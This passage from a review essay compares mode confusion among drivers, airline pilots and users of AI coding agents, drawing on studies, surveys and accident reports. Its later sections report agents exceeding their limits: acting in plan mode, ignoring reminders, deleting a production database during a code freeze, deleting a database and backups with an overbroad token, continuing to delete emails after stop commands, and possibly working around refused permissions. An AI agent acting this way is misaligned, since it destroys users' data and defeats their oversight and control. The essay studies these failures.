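| Driver was confused about the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues class the last three rows as mode confusion, but the evidence for this varies. A driver who lets go of the wheel in Level 2 may think that Level 3 is active, may have misunderstood the instructions, or may be acting on a habit from Level 3 while knowing that the mode has changed. In two of the 11 cases the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like testing the system than confusion. A driver who holds the wheel in Level 3 may be confused about the mode or may not trust the automation. One of these drivers reported still "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems", which suggests confusion in that case.

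The three cases in the last row are more convincing because the drivers described their own uncertainty. One said, "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in." Someone who knows they are unsure doesn't hold a false belief, and Bredereke and Lankenau would not count them as confused. But two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, and it returned to manual driving instead. Anyone who acted on that expectation would have left the car with nobody steering. All three cases occurred the first time the car asked the driver to take over.

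Some of the best evidence of false beliefs is in the first row, which the researchers class as a problem with transitions. Three drivers switched off Level 2 by braking or holding down the accelerator. They noticed only after some time, from the dashboard, and could not explain why it had happened. Until then, they presumably thought the automation was still on. They repeated the mistake, so noticing the change had not taught them its cause.

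The comparison between dashboards is less informative. Drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 four times with a design that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel and seven times with one that showed a small icon. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the display matters. Drivers also tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable, 16 times with the first design and three times with the second. Kim and colleagues attribute this larger difference to trial and error, having found nothing in the displays or interviews to explain it. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the larger difference, but the smaller one should be treated with at least as much caution.

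Kim and colleagues conclude that a better display can't solve the whole problem, because drivers also need to understand the rules that determine when the car changes modes. *Mind Over Matter*, a paper from the same year apparently based on the same 16 drivers, also attributes part of the problem to factors other than the interface.

### Weeks of ordinary driving

All of these studies except Endsley's put a researcher in the car for an hour or so. In a naturalistic study, researchers equip a car with cameras and recorders and let someone drive it for weeks without an observer. The recorders log the car's speed, the driver's use of the controls and the state of each automated system from the car's internal network, and its location from satellite positioning. Researchers don't have to ask the driver anything, and the recordings include commutes and other routine trips on which the driver has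 stopped thinking about the study.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, recorded ten people driving a Volvo S90. The longer they used its partial automation, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. ("Disengagement" here means the driver's inattention, not the automation switching off.) Growing familiarity is a likelier explanation than growing confusion about the mode, so the trend is another reason not to treat hands-off driving as evidence of a false belief.

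Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied what drivers do when a system hands back control. Fourteen people in the Boston area each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. The car's partial automation system, Super Cruise, allows hands-free driving on mapped highways while a camera monitors the driver's head position. Participants received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

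A computer filter searched the vehicle data for moments when Super Cruise signaled the driver to take over immediately, and trained coders checked each one on video. There were 265 such disengagements over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, about one every 21 miles. Coders reviewed 187 of them frame by frame, at 30 frames a second, from ten seconds before the disengagement to ten seconds after. These were the cases in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds.

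| | 5 seconds before | 5 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of glances at the road | 83% | 68% |
| Share of glances at the instrument cluster | 8% | 27% |

Drivers also shifted their gaze from one area to another 44% more often in the ten seconds after the request than in the ten seconds before it, and their long looks at the road became much shorter. Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel about a second and a half after the request, but their glances at the road didn't start to recover until about six seconds after it.

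Gershon and colleagues think that drivers were probably looking to see why the automation had disengaged or what state it was now in. In 89% of these events, Super Cruise stopped steering but adaptive cruise control stayed on, and in the rest everything switched off. Drivers therefore had to work out which functions were still active. Drivers in Monsaingeon and colleagues' simulator often got this wrong, even after practice.

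The glances don't show whether drivers found out which mode the car was in. A driver may look at the instrument cluster because they don't know the mode, because they know it and want confirmation, or because a message has appeared there. The study also covers only disengagements that the car announced. A driver who switches off the automation by brushing the wheel, and doesn't notice, has no reason to look down, so the most dangerous kind of confusion may produce no change in glances.

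### The recorded mode and the inferred belief

The car's software must track its own mode to apply the right rules, and a recorder on the car's network can save the mode with the time. The recorder can't capture what the driver believes the mode to be. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, call mode awareness a latent variable, meaning one that researchers must infer from things they can observe.

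Their example is a driver who reads and answers a text message while using a Level 2 system. The driver may believe that the car no longer needs supervision, or may know that it does and answer anyway, which is misuse, and the video would look the same in both cases. A driver who is wrong about the mode may also behave correctly, by luck or because the interface prompts them to. A count based on behaviour can therefore include drivers who were not confused and miss drivers who were. Van der Ploeg and colleagues add that distraction and a heavy workload can produce the same slow reactions as mode confusion.

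*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* sets out a formal way to represent a person's beliefs about the mode. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between states that nobody can see directly, and an analyst estimates them from the visible signs that each state tends to produce. For a single piece of behaviour, the strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

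$$\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{driver is wrong about the mode})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{driver is right about the mode})}$$

Both teams filmed drivers' hands, but the confusions in Warwickshire are more convincing than most of the hands-off cases in Gothenburg. Hardly anyone would take both hands off the wheel for several seconds on a fast road knowing that the car was in manual mode, so this behavior is far more likely in a driver who is confused about the mode than in one who isn't. In Level 2, many people let go while knowing which mode they are in, so the ratio of those two likelihoods is much closer to one.

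A driver's statements can also raise the ratio, as when the driver in Momen and colleagues' study admitted having thought that Autopilot was on. Naturalistic studies usually forgo such statements in order to collect weeks of data. Gershon and colleagues could time changes in the automation to within a fraction of a second, but they had no comparable record of when the driver understood each change, and they don't report a count of mode confusions.

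### How the agent's hazard differs

When a car's automation silently disengages, a task such as steering goes undone until the driver takes over. By contrast, an agent in a looser permission mode than its user believes may edit or delete files that the user thought were safe until the next approval prompt, and the user has to stop it.

Both cars and agents have exceptions to this pattern. Endsley's car sped up when she did not want it to, and an agent waiting at a prompt while its user thinks it is working does less than the user believes. The waiting agent is the closest match to the disengaged car, but it usually only wastes time.

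Drivers also discover their mistake sooner than agent users do. If nobody is steering, the car starts to drift or fails to follow the next bend, usually within seconds. The drivers in Wilson and colleagues' study relied on such cues because the dashboard often failed to alert them. An agent's user has no similar cue. If a session is in auto mode and the user believes it is in Manual, the first sign may be a prompt that doesn't appear, and people are bad at noticing something missing. The user may also be away, like the Cursor user who discovered the mode change after coming back to about 50 unwanted files.

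A delay of hours makes the mistake harder to repair because later work may depend on the unwanted changes. Still, a user can often restore files from version control. Deleting a remote database or sending an email is closer to a driver's collision, which can't be undone.

The confusion rates from these studies don't apply to agents, but some of the causes probably do. Drivers switched automation off while using the wheel and pedals for another purpose. Similarly, a Claude Code user who presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode may approve the plan instead. Two of the Gothenburg drivers expected the car to return to its previous mode when Level 3 ended. A user may expect the same when planning ends, but the next mode depends on which answer they choose.

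An agent's user needs more from a mode display than a driver does. After a disengagement, the driver mainly needs to know what the car is doing now. Someone who returns to an agent after two hours also needs to know which modes were active while they were away, when the mode changed and what the agent did in each. A status bar that correctly reads "manual" doesn't show that the session was in auto for the first hour.

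## Surveys and interviews of pilots, drivers and agent users

A survey is the cheapest way to estimate how common mode confusion is. Researchers can ask hundreds of people about a whole year, while cameras in a car capture a few hours of one person's driving. But people can report only the confusion they later noticed, and some, like one of the drivers in Warwickshire, never notice it.

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people how a system works and checking their answers. But someone's general understanding of a system doesn't show what they believed at a given moment. A driver who knows that lane centring can switch itself off may still not notice when it does so on a particular bend, while a driver who doesn't know this may see from the dashboard that it is off.

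### Pilots' recollections of a year's flying

In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) asked 145 pilots to choose a range for how often they had experienced mode confusion in their last year of flying. The pilots volunteered in June 2021 through an association of Gol airline crew and through message groups, and 81% flew the Boeing 737.

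| Mode confusions in the last year | Pilots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 1–3 | 75 |
| 4–6 | 17 |
| 6–10 | 3 |
| 10–15 | 1 |
| More than 20 | 1 |

The average was 2.01 a year, with a margin of error of 0.40. Taking the midpoint of each range, and 20 for the highest, reproduces this figure:

$$\frac{0\cdot 48+2\cdot 75+5\cdot 17+8\cdot 3+12.5\cdot 1+20\cdot 1}{145}=2.01$$

The average is less precise than it looks. One pilot accounts for 7% of the total but described mode confusion as rare, which suggests that the pilot made a mistake on the form.

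A bigger problem is that pilots can't report confusions they never noticed or have forgotten. If a pilot has $N$ confusions in a year and notices and remembers a share $q$ of them, the survey records only $qN$. Two reported confusions could mean two in total, or eight if the pilot noticed and remembered only a quarter. When asked how the confusion came to light, 113 pilots said they had noticed it themselves, 24 said a colleague had pointed it out, and only two credited an alert. Albano and colleagues take this as a sign that the lapses are brief, but the survey had no question about how long pilots took to notice them, which could have been a second or ten minutes.

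Among pilots with more than 12,000 flight hours, 53% recalled no confusion in the last year, compared with 12% of those with 4,000 hours or fewer. Experienced pilots may be confused less often, or they may notice their confusion less often. Both explanations are plausible, because in Sarter and Woods's simulator, experience helped with some tasks but hardly at all with the aborted takeoff.

The pilots agreed much more about where confusion arises. When asked which phase of flight was most prone to it, 36% chose the approach, 23% the go-around and 22% the descent, while nobody chose cruise. These answers are opinions about risk, but the pilots also listed the modes in which they had experienced confusion or surprise. The top three all belonged to vertical navigation (VNAV), which flies the aircraft along a programmed profile of altitudes and speeds. Sixty-three pilots named its speed mode,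 54 its path mode and 36 its altitude mode.

An indirect mode change in VNAV could explain much of this. In path mode, the aircraft follows a planned line down towards the airport. If an unexpected tailwind pushes it along too fast, the automation lets it drift up to 150 feet from that line. If the aircraft still can't hold the path without gaining more speed, the automation switches to speed mode and abandons the path. The pilot then has to get back to the right altitude at one of the busiest times of the flight. A "DRAG REQUIRED" message appears on the screen of the keyboard unit pilots use to program the route, but only once there is already a problem.

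Most of the confusions the pilots described were harmless. Eighty-one pilots reported no effect on the flight, 40 had to correct the aircraft's vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or had to go around. One pilot ticked "accident" but gave no details. The pilots most often blamed high workload and "lack of situational or mode awareness", with 41 answers each, but the second comes close to restating the problem and so explains little.

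*Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch pilots, found a similar figure for surprises, an average of about three per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. Surveys are better suited to counting surprises than confusions, because people always notice when they are surprised. The two figures can't be compared directly because they count different events.

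In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested knowledge instead of memory by asking 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation did something unexpected. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct. This range is too wide to support a general claim that pilots do or don't understand their automation, because the answer depends on which behaviour they are asked about.

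### What owners think their cars do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan owners who regularly used their car's partial automation (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Design intent gets lost in translation*). Each owner watched a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other, then said how they thought their own car would respond.

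Lane centring stays on during this manoeuvre in the Ford and Nissan systems but stops in the Tesla and GM systems. A Tesla driver then has to switch it back on, while a GM car can resume it automatically, but only after the driver has returned to the middle of the lane. Yet most owners in all four groups thought their lane centring stayed on. Fewer thought it stopped and resumed automatically, and only a small minority thought it switched off completely.

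Most Tesla and GM owners were wrong, and theirs was the more dangerous mistake, because a driver who has nudged the car sideways may expect steering help that is no longer there. Ford and Nissan owners were mostly right, but their answers were so similar to the others that many of them were probably just making the same assumption, which happened to be true of their cars.

Some researchers argue that systems that stop steering when the driver steers avoid mode confusion, because the driver and the car never steer at the same time. But most owners of these cars didn't know this simple rule.

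Before the main survey, respondents had to find three items on a picture of a dashboard, including the one that shows whether the car is helping to steer. Exactly half of the otherwise eligible people failed, some presumably because they didn't really own such a car. So the owners who were wrong about lane centring had been careful enough to pass this test, and they knew where to look for the feature's status.

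Owners were also wrong about whether they could take their hands off the wheel.

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring while the driver steers within the lane | Stops | Stops | Stays on | Stays on |
| Extended hands-free driving | Not allowed | Allowed on some roads | Allowed on some roads | Not allowed |
| Owners who thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer | 45% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
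| Owners who drove with both hands off at least sometimes | 81% | 74% | 77% | 66% |

GM advertises hands-free driving, but owners of its cars were the least likely to think their cars allowed it for long. Behaviour again did not reliably indicate belief, since far more Tesla owners took their hands off the wheel at least sometimes than thought the car allowed it for 30 seconds.

Owners' stated intentions didn't match their stated beliefs about lane centring either. Mueller and colleagues showed them videos of their car overtaking a pickup that was towing a trailer right on the lane line. Ford and Nissan owners were 26% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side, and 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that Tesla and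 GM drivers hold back from steering because repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance.

If so, these drivers must have noticed the system switching off, even though most of them answered that it stays on. This is possible, since drivers in Monsaingeon and colleagues' simulator learned to take over the steering without learning which system had disengaged. Alternatively, people who like to steer may buy different cars. All of these answers also describe intentions formed while watching a video.

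In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2024) gave 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, seven scenarios and asked who would be in control after the driver intervened. In one scenario, respondents imagined pressing the brake while using partial automation. Of these respondents, 87.4% thought the driver would then control the speed, and 76.9% thought the driver would also have to steer. Few people in the survey chose "I don't know", so most of the remaining 23% must have expected the car to keep steering.

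The right answers to the survey's questions depend on the car. Owner's manuals from nine car makers show that braking switches off different functions in different brands and models. In some cars, holding down the accelerator for long enough also switches off some of the assistance, and some drivers in Gothenburg lost it by accident this way. The survey therefore measures expectations rather than mistakes, and about half of the respondents had never used adaptive cruise control. Respondents disagreed most about whether the car still controls its speed after the driver turns the wheel, and whether it still steers after the driver presses the accelerator, so any design will surprise some people in these situations.

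More than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any of these interventions in partial automation. If they did, a wrong belief about steering would seldom cause harm. The IIHS figures on hands-free driving are a reason to doubt these answers, although the Delft question concerned only the moments after an intervention.

A driver can also be unaware that a mode exists. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. They included only models and trims that a Consumer Reports catalogue listed as having both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, so any owner who said their car lacked either feature was wrong. Of these owners, 17.1% said their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it lacked lane keeping, some of the latter confidently.

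Owners who were wrong or unsure tended to cite a lack of information and never having tried the feature. Those who were right and confident had usually used it, seen clear feedback in the car or had a dealer explain it. Some of the "no" answers may come from haste, since the median respondent finished the survey in just over three minutes. Every car in the sample had both features, so the survey couldn't detect owners who believed their car had a feature it lacked.

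### What agent users say they understand

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how well they understand their agents and how they handle approval prompts. The first two rows cover all 115 respondents, and the rest cover the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully understands the agent's behaviour | 73.0% |
| Doubts whether agents do what they claim to be doing | 62.6% |
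| Pays close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims permission requests | 33.6% |
| Approves requests by default | 20.6% |

The first two shares overlap, so at least 41 of the 115 people claimed full understanding and also doubted what their agents told them. These answers can be consistent, because someone can know how an agent works in principle and still distrust its account of a particular task. The gap between the third and fourth rows is harder to explain. More than a fifth of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions but didn't say they read the requests carefully, which shows how much such answers depend on the question's wording.

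In the interviews, almost half of the 18 participants described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the agent's output and other "observable things". Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, but also note that people usually overestimate their understanding.

The eight respondents who weren't asked the permission questions may be the most interesting for mode confusion. The survey ended for them when they answered that they had not noticed agents asking for permission before acting. Some may have deliberately turned prompts off. Others may have used an agent in a permissive mode without knowing that stricter modes existed, as some of the Delft car owners didn't know about their cars' lane keeping.

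The interviews come closer to identifying specific false beliefs. One participant was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the requests stopped, but the agent kept working. The participant concluded that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found another method that needed no permission. The participant couldn't tell which had happened, and that uncertainty is a failure of mode awareness in either case.

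Another participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent stayed within its permissions, so it may have misread the participant's intention. This would be mode confusion only if the participant believed that naming one project in the request technically restricted the agent to it, which is unclear from the published account.

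Both participants had something to report because they noticed that prompts had stopped or that files had changed when they shouldn't have. The survey can't show how often this happens to others. Salerno and colleagues didn't ask respondents which permission mode their agent was in, and after a trial run they removed a question about unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers seemed too restrictive. One interviewee asked for a permanent display of active permissions. Another found individual requests easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing when permissions were bypassed.

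### Novices thinking aloud

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) got closer to what people believe at a given moment by having them talk while they worked. Thirty-one people who had never used an agent each spent an hour on two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with either Manus or Operator, an OpenAI browser agent that has since become part of ChatGPT's agent mode. The interviewer occasionally asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next, much as Sarter and Woods had asked their pilots.

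A main finding was that the agents' behaviour didn't match people's mental models. Several participants misunderstood "Take Over", a control that lets the user briefly operate the agent's browser. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

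Other participants were wrong about whether the agent was working at all. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze without showing a message, and many people didn't realise anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. An ordinary survey would have missed any of these cases of mistaken activity that the participant never discovered.

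Manus also accepted new instructions while working on earlier ones, and displayed a message to tell users this. Some participants missed the message, and others hesitated because they feared typing would disrupt the agent or lose its progress. Two people wanted a pause or stop button. A user who wrongly believes an agent can't take a correction mid-task will let it continue in the wrong direction, which is the error of omission that Sarter and Woods described in pilots.

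Most of this confusion would not have shown up in satisfaction ratings. Average scores for each combination of task and agent ranged from about 70 to 91 on a standard 100-point usability scale, and participants often praised agents that had failed. All the participants were new to agents, so some of the confusion may fade with practice. Also, neither product in the study had permission modes like those of a coding agent.

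Shome and colleagues recorded the screen and participants' voices, so they could have compared each answer with what the agent was doing at the time. They looked for themes instead, and don't report how often the answers were wrong.

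## Accident and incident reports

Surveys can't record mode confusion that nobody noticed, but a serious accident sometimes reveals it. Investigators work out what the machine was doing, second by second, and compare this with what its operators seem to have believed. Recorded data often establishes what the machine did, but investigators have to interview the operators to learn what they believed, or infer it if they died.

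### The descent near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. It descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800 and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 people.

The autopilot had two modes for a descent like this. In one, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in the other, a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a push-button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach.

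The French investigators could not establish why the aircraft descended so fast. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls a mistake by the crew "quite probable" and a fault in the autopilot's control panel very improbable. The captain might have forgotten to switch to the angle mode, tried to switch and failed, or mechanically dialled in the number from his briefing.

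These explanations imply different beliefs, though the aircraft would have flown the same path in either case. A pilot who tried to switch modes would have wrongly believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. One who dialled "33" out of habit might have known that it was in vertical speed mode, which would make the error a slip in Norman's sense.

The recorded data did not show which explanation was correct. Fire destroyed the tape in the official flight data recorder, but a second recorder held the same data, covering more than 200 measurements. These did not include the pilots' commands on the autopilot panel or what the screens displayed. By comparing the recorded flight with simulations and reading the memories of onboard computers, the investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. They had no comparable evidence of which mode the captain thought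 it was in. About 30 seconds into the descent he said something about needing to watch it, which fits any of the explanations.

Whatever the original mistake was, the crew then failed to notice that the aircraft was descending four times as fast as it should have been, with its nose unusually low and its speed rising. The investigators attributed this lapse partly to a late change of approach, which kept both pilots busy lining up with the runway, and partly to poor communication and missed cross-checks. The two pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, and the aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground.

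After the accident, the designers added two digits to the display, so that 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". That looks wrong to a pilot who expects 3.3 degrees, whether the pilot chose the wrong mode or the wrong number, so the designers didn't need to know which mistake the captain had made.

### The autothrottle in San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot behind them.

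The table takes the sequence of events from the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot's beliefs come from *Lasting Impact* (2015), in which Rosenkrans reports them as two NTSB investigators described them.

| What the pilot flying did | What the automation did | What he expected |
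|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change" because the aircraft was too high | Began to climb towards the 3,000 feet he had set for an abandoned landing | A faster descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Switched the autothrottle to "hold", in which it does not control speed | The autothrottle would control speed again after his adjustment |
| Continued the descent as the speed fell below 137 knots, the proper approach speed | Left the autothrottle in hold | The autothrottle would wake up and keep a safe minimum speed |

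The autothrottle had a wake-up feature, but it didn't work in hold mode. The display highlighted the change to hold for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The crew became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet. The instructor called out "speed" and added power at 90 feet and 110 knots, according to slides from the NTSB, but by then the aircraft could not climb away.

The pilot flying was wrong about both the mode and its scope. He thought automatic speed control was on, and he thought the wake-up feature covered this situation. A more prominent display might not have helped, because he could have read "hold" correctly and still expected the autothrottle to protect him.

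The investigators had to infer other parts of what happened. They thought he had forgotten the 3,000-foot setting, which he had entered less than a minute earlier, and that the instructor missed the selection of flight level change because he was probably attending to the flaps. They also thought the crew reacted slowly to the falling speed because pilots check the speed less often when they believe the automation is controlling it. This explanation is plausible and fits decades of research, but the pilots were also tired and busy.

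His misunderstanding was not unusual. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he hadn't understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was "widely known at all". The NTSB listed the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training among the accident's contributing factors. These findings support Rushby's view that most automation surprises come from bad designs rather than from individual pilots' odd beliefs.

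Yet one of Asiana's ground instructors knew about the exception and said he had warned a class that included this pilot. If so, the pilot had heard the correct rule and still acted on the wrong one. He might have passed a test on the rule on the day of the class.

Hold mode also replaced a step that pilots used to take themselves. According to Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust temporarily. The newer system detects that the pilot is moving the levers and gives up control, so the mode changes indirectly, without a command from the pilot.

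Another obscure mode change could have saved the aircraft. If the pilots had turned off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, but they turned off only one. The NTSB found no mention in the 777's manuals that turning off both would have this effect.

### Automation that switches off, and automation that stays on

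The 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 is closer to a driver not noticing that the car's automation has disengaged. While the crew investigated a problem with the nose landing gear, somebody inadvertently disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began a slow descent that the crew didn't detect, and it crashed in the Florida Everglades. The FAA's case study of the Strasbourg crash cites flight 401 as one of the accidents that led to ground-warning systems, which warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, regardless of what they believe about the autopilot.

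One well-known road death involved no missed disengagement, though it can look similar. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He may have overestimated what Autopilot could detect, which would be a mistake about its scope, or he may have known its limits and ignored them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the taxonomy of failures between people and agents, classes the case as dependency that grew with routine use.

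### Plan modes that did not hold

Agent incidents rarely get an official investigation. The evidence usually consists of a user's complaint, sometimes with a reply from the company.

In April 2026, a Cursor user running version 3.0.16 started the thread *I can't believe this bug is back again*. The agent was in plan mode and had asked what the work should cover. When the user answered, it replied, "The plan already covers exactly that. Switching to agent mode to execute it," and requested the switch. According to the user's account, the software recorded the request as rejected, but the next system message put the agent into agent mode. The user noticed in time to prevent any edits.

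The agent mistook an answer about the plan for permission to carry it out, much as another Cursor agent had misread "let's use it". In a separate failure, the software then apparently changed the mode despite the rejection. The user reasonably believed the session would stay in plan mode, but it briefly did not.

Cursor's staff said they were already tracking this class of bug. They suggested turning off automatic mode switching and adding "stay in plan mode" when answering the agent's questions. They also asked for an identifier that would let engineers trace the exact request, but the user declined, partly over privacy. Staff said that without it they would be guessing at the cause from the code. As at Strasbourg, the public record does not establish the cause, although a more detailed record of this incident may have existed.

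In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, the user who came back to about 50 unwanted files described a different trigger. An instruction the user had not typed appeared in the conversation, telling the agent to implement the plan and not stop until it had finished every task. When asked what had happened, the agent said the user had told it to implement the plan, and anyone who read only the conversation could easily have agreed.

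GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, Copilot CLI, also has a plan mode. According to GitHub (2026), the agent in this mode analyses the request, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan. One user complained that when a plan file already existed, the agent treated a new planning request as a signal to continue, and that it implemented the work, committed it and pushed it to the shared repository before the user could review anything. The user had expected every planning request to need a new approval. It is unclear from the complaint whether the software was supposed to enforce that approval or only instruct the model to wait for it.

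In another Cursor thread, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent edited files and made commits in plan mode. Later in the session, after an explicit warning and with system reminders forbidding changes, it tried to install a package and modify a file. A clearer display of the mode would not have helped, because the user knew by then that plan mode was unreliable.

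### An agent mode that only read

The opposite failure appears in the thread *Cursor CLI Agent mode appears enabled, but assistant remains stuck in Ask/read-only*. Agent mode appeared to be on in the user's March 2026 version, but the agent kept refusing to run commands because it was in "Ask mode". The user repeatedly told it that agent mode was on, and had to copy and run each command by hand.

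Cursor's staff confirmed that the mode shown on screen could differ from the mode given in the model's instructions. They suggested starting a new chat or typing "You are in Agent mode. Execute commands directly." The message worked, though not on the first attempt. Cursor later fixed the problem.

A typed sentence could help, which suggests that the software was not blocking the commands and that only the model's instructions stopped it from running them. If so, the user was right about what the software allowed, and the instructions described the wrong mode. This made little difference to the user, because the display indicated that the agent would act and it didn't.

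### Limits that agents ignored

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a company founder's production database, although the founder had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Afterwards the agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

The founder may have thought the software enforced the freeze, or he may have repeated the instruction because he doubted it would hold. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* treats the event as a failure of control, which the evidence supports better than a claim about his beliefs. The paper describes a prohibition typed into a prompt as one request that the agent weighs against others.

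Another user, a director of alignment at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting the messages in her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She could see what the agent was doing, so she was not mistaken about its activity. If she believed that a stop command would work immediately, she was wrong about the control rather than the mode.

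An incident at PocketOS is a more likely example of a false belief about permissions. A Cursor agent was doing routine work on a test system with an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete production data, and the agent used it to delete the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Judging by the token's purpose, whoever issued it probably didn't know how much it allowed. What an agent can do depends on more than its permission mode, so someone could know the mode exactly and still be wrong about what a token allows.

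The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause.

| Case | Most likely cause | Evidence of what the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | False belief under a correct display | Interviews with the pilots |
| Strasbourg | False belief or wrong number, under a display that was easy to misread | Inference from the briefing and the descent |
| Cursor shows agent mode but only reads | Wrong display | The user kept asking for changes |
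| Cursor switches mode after a rejection | Software fault, after the agent misread an answer | The user objected to the switch |
| Cursor creates about 50 files | Probably a software fault | The user asked how the mode had changed |
| Copilot CLI implements during planning | Agent ignored a limit, or the software never enforced one | The user expected to review the plan |
| Cursor attempts changes despite reminders | Agent ignored a limit | The user already distrusted plan mode |
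| Replit deletes a database | Agent ignored a limit | Repeated instructions, which fit more than one belief |
| OpenClaw deletes emails | Agent did not stop when told to | The user could see the deletions |
| PocketOS loses its database | Probably a false belief about a token | Inference from the token's purpose |

Only the Asiana pilots told investigators in detail what they had thought the automation would do. In the agent cases, what the user believed has to be inferred from a complaint about something else.

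### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* attempts to classify such failures systematically. The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, as they stood in June 2026. They searched for agents by product name, tag and title, then removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They then excluded cases that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people, leaving 695 incidents.

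They sorted the 695 incidents into 12 types of failure and two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, as in an ordinary chat. At high autonomy, the agent made decisions and acted on them itself. An incident could count under several types, so the totals in the table add up to more than 695.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
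|---|---|---|---|
| Agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| User couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Failure went undetected | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Agent's role was unclear | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| User couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| User saw the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Agent's behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 | 56 |
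| User became unhealthily dependent | 49 | 5 | 54 |
| Delegated authority spread to other purposes | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Attempt to stop or take over failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| User couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 19 | 19 | 38 |

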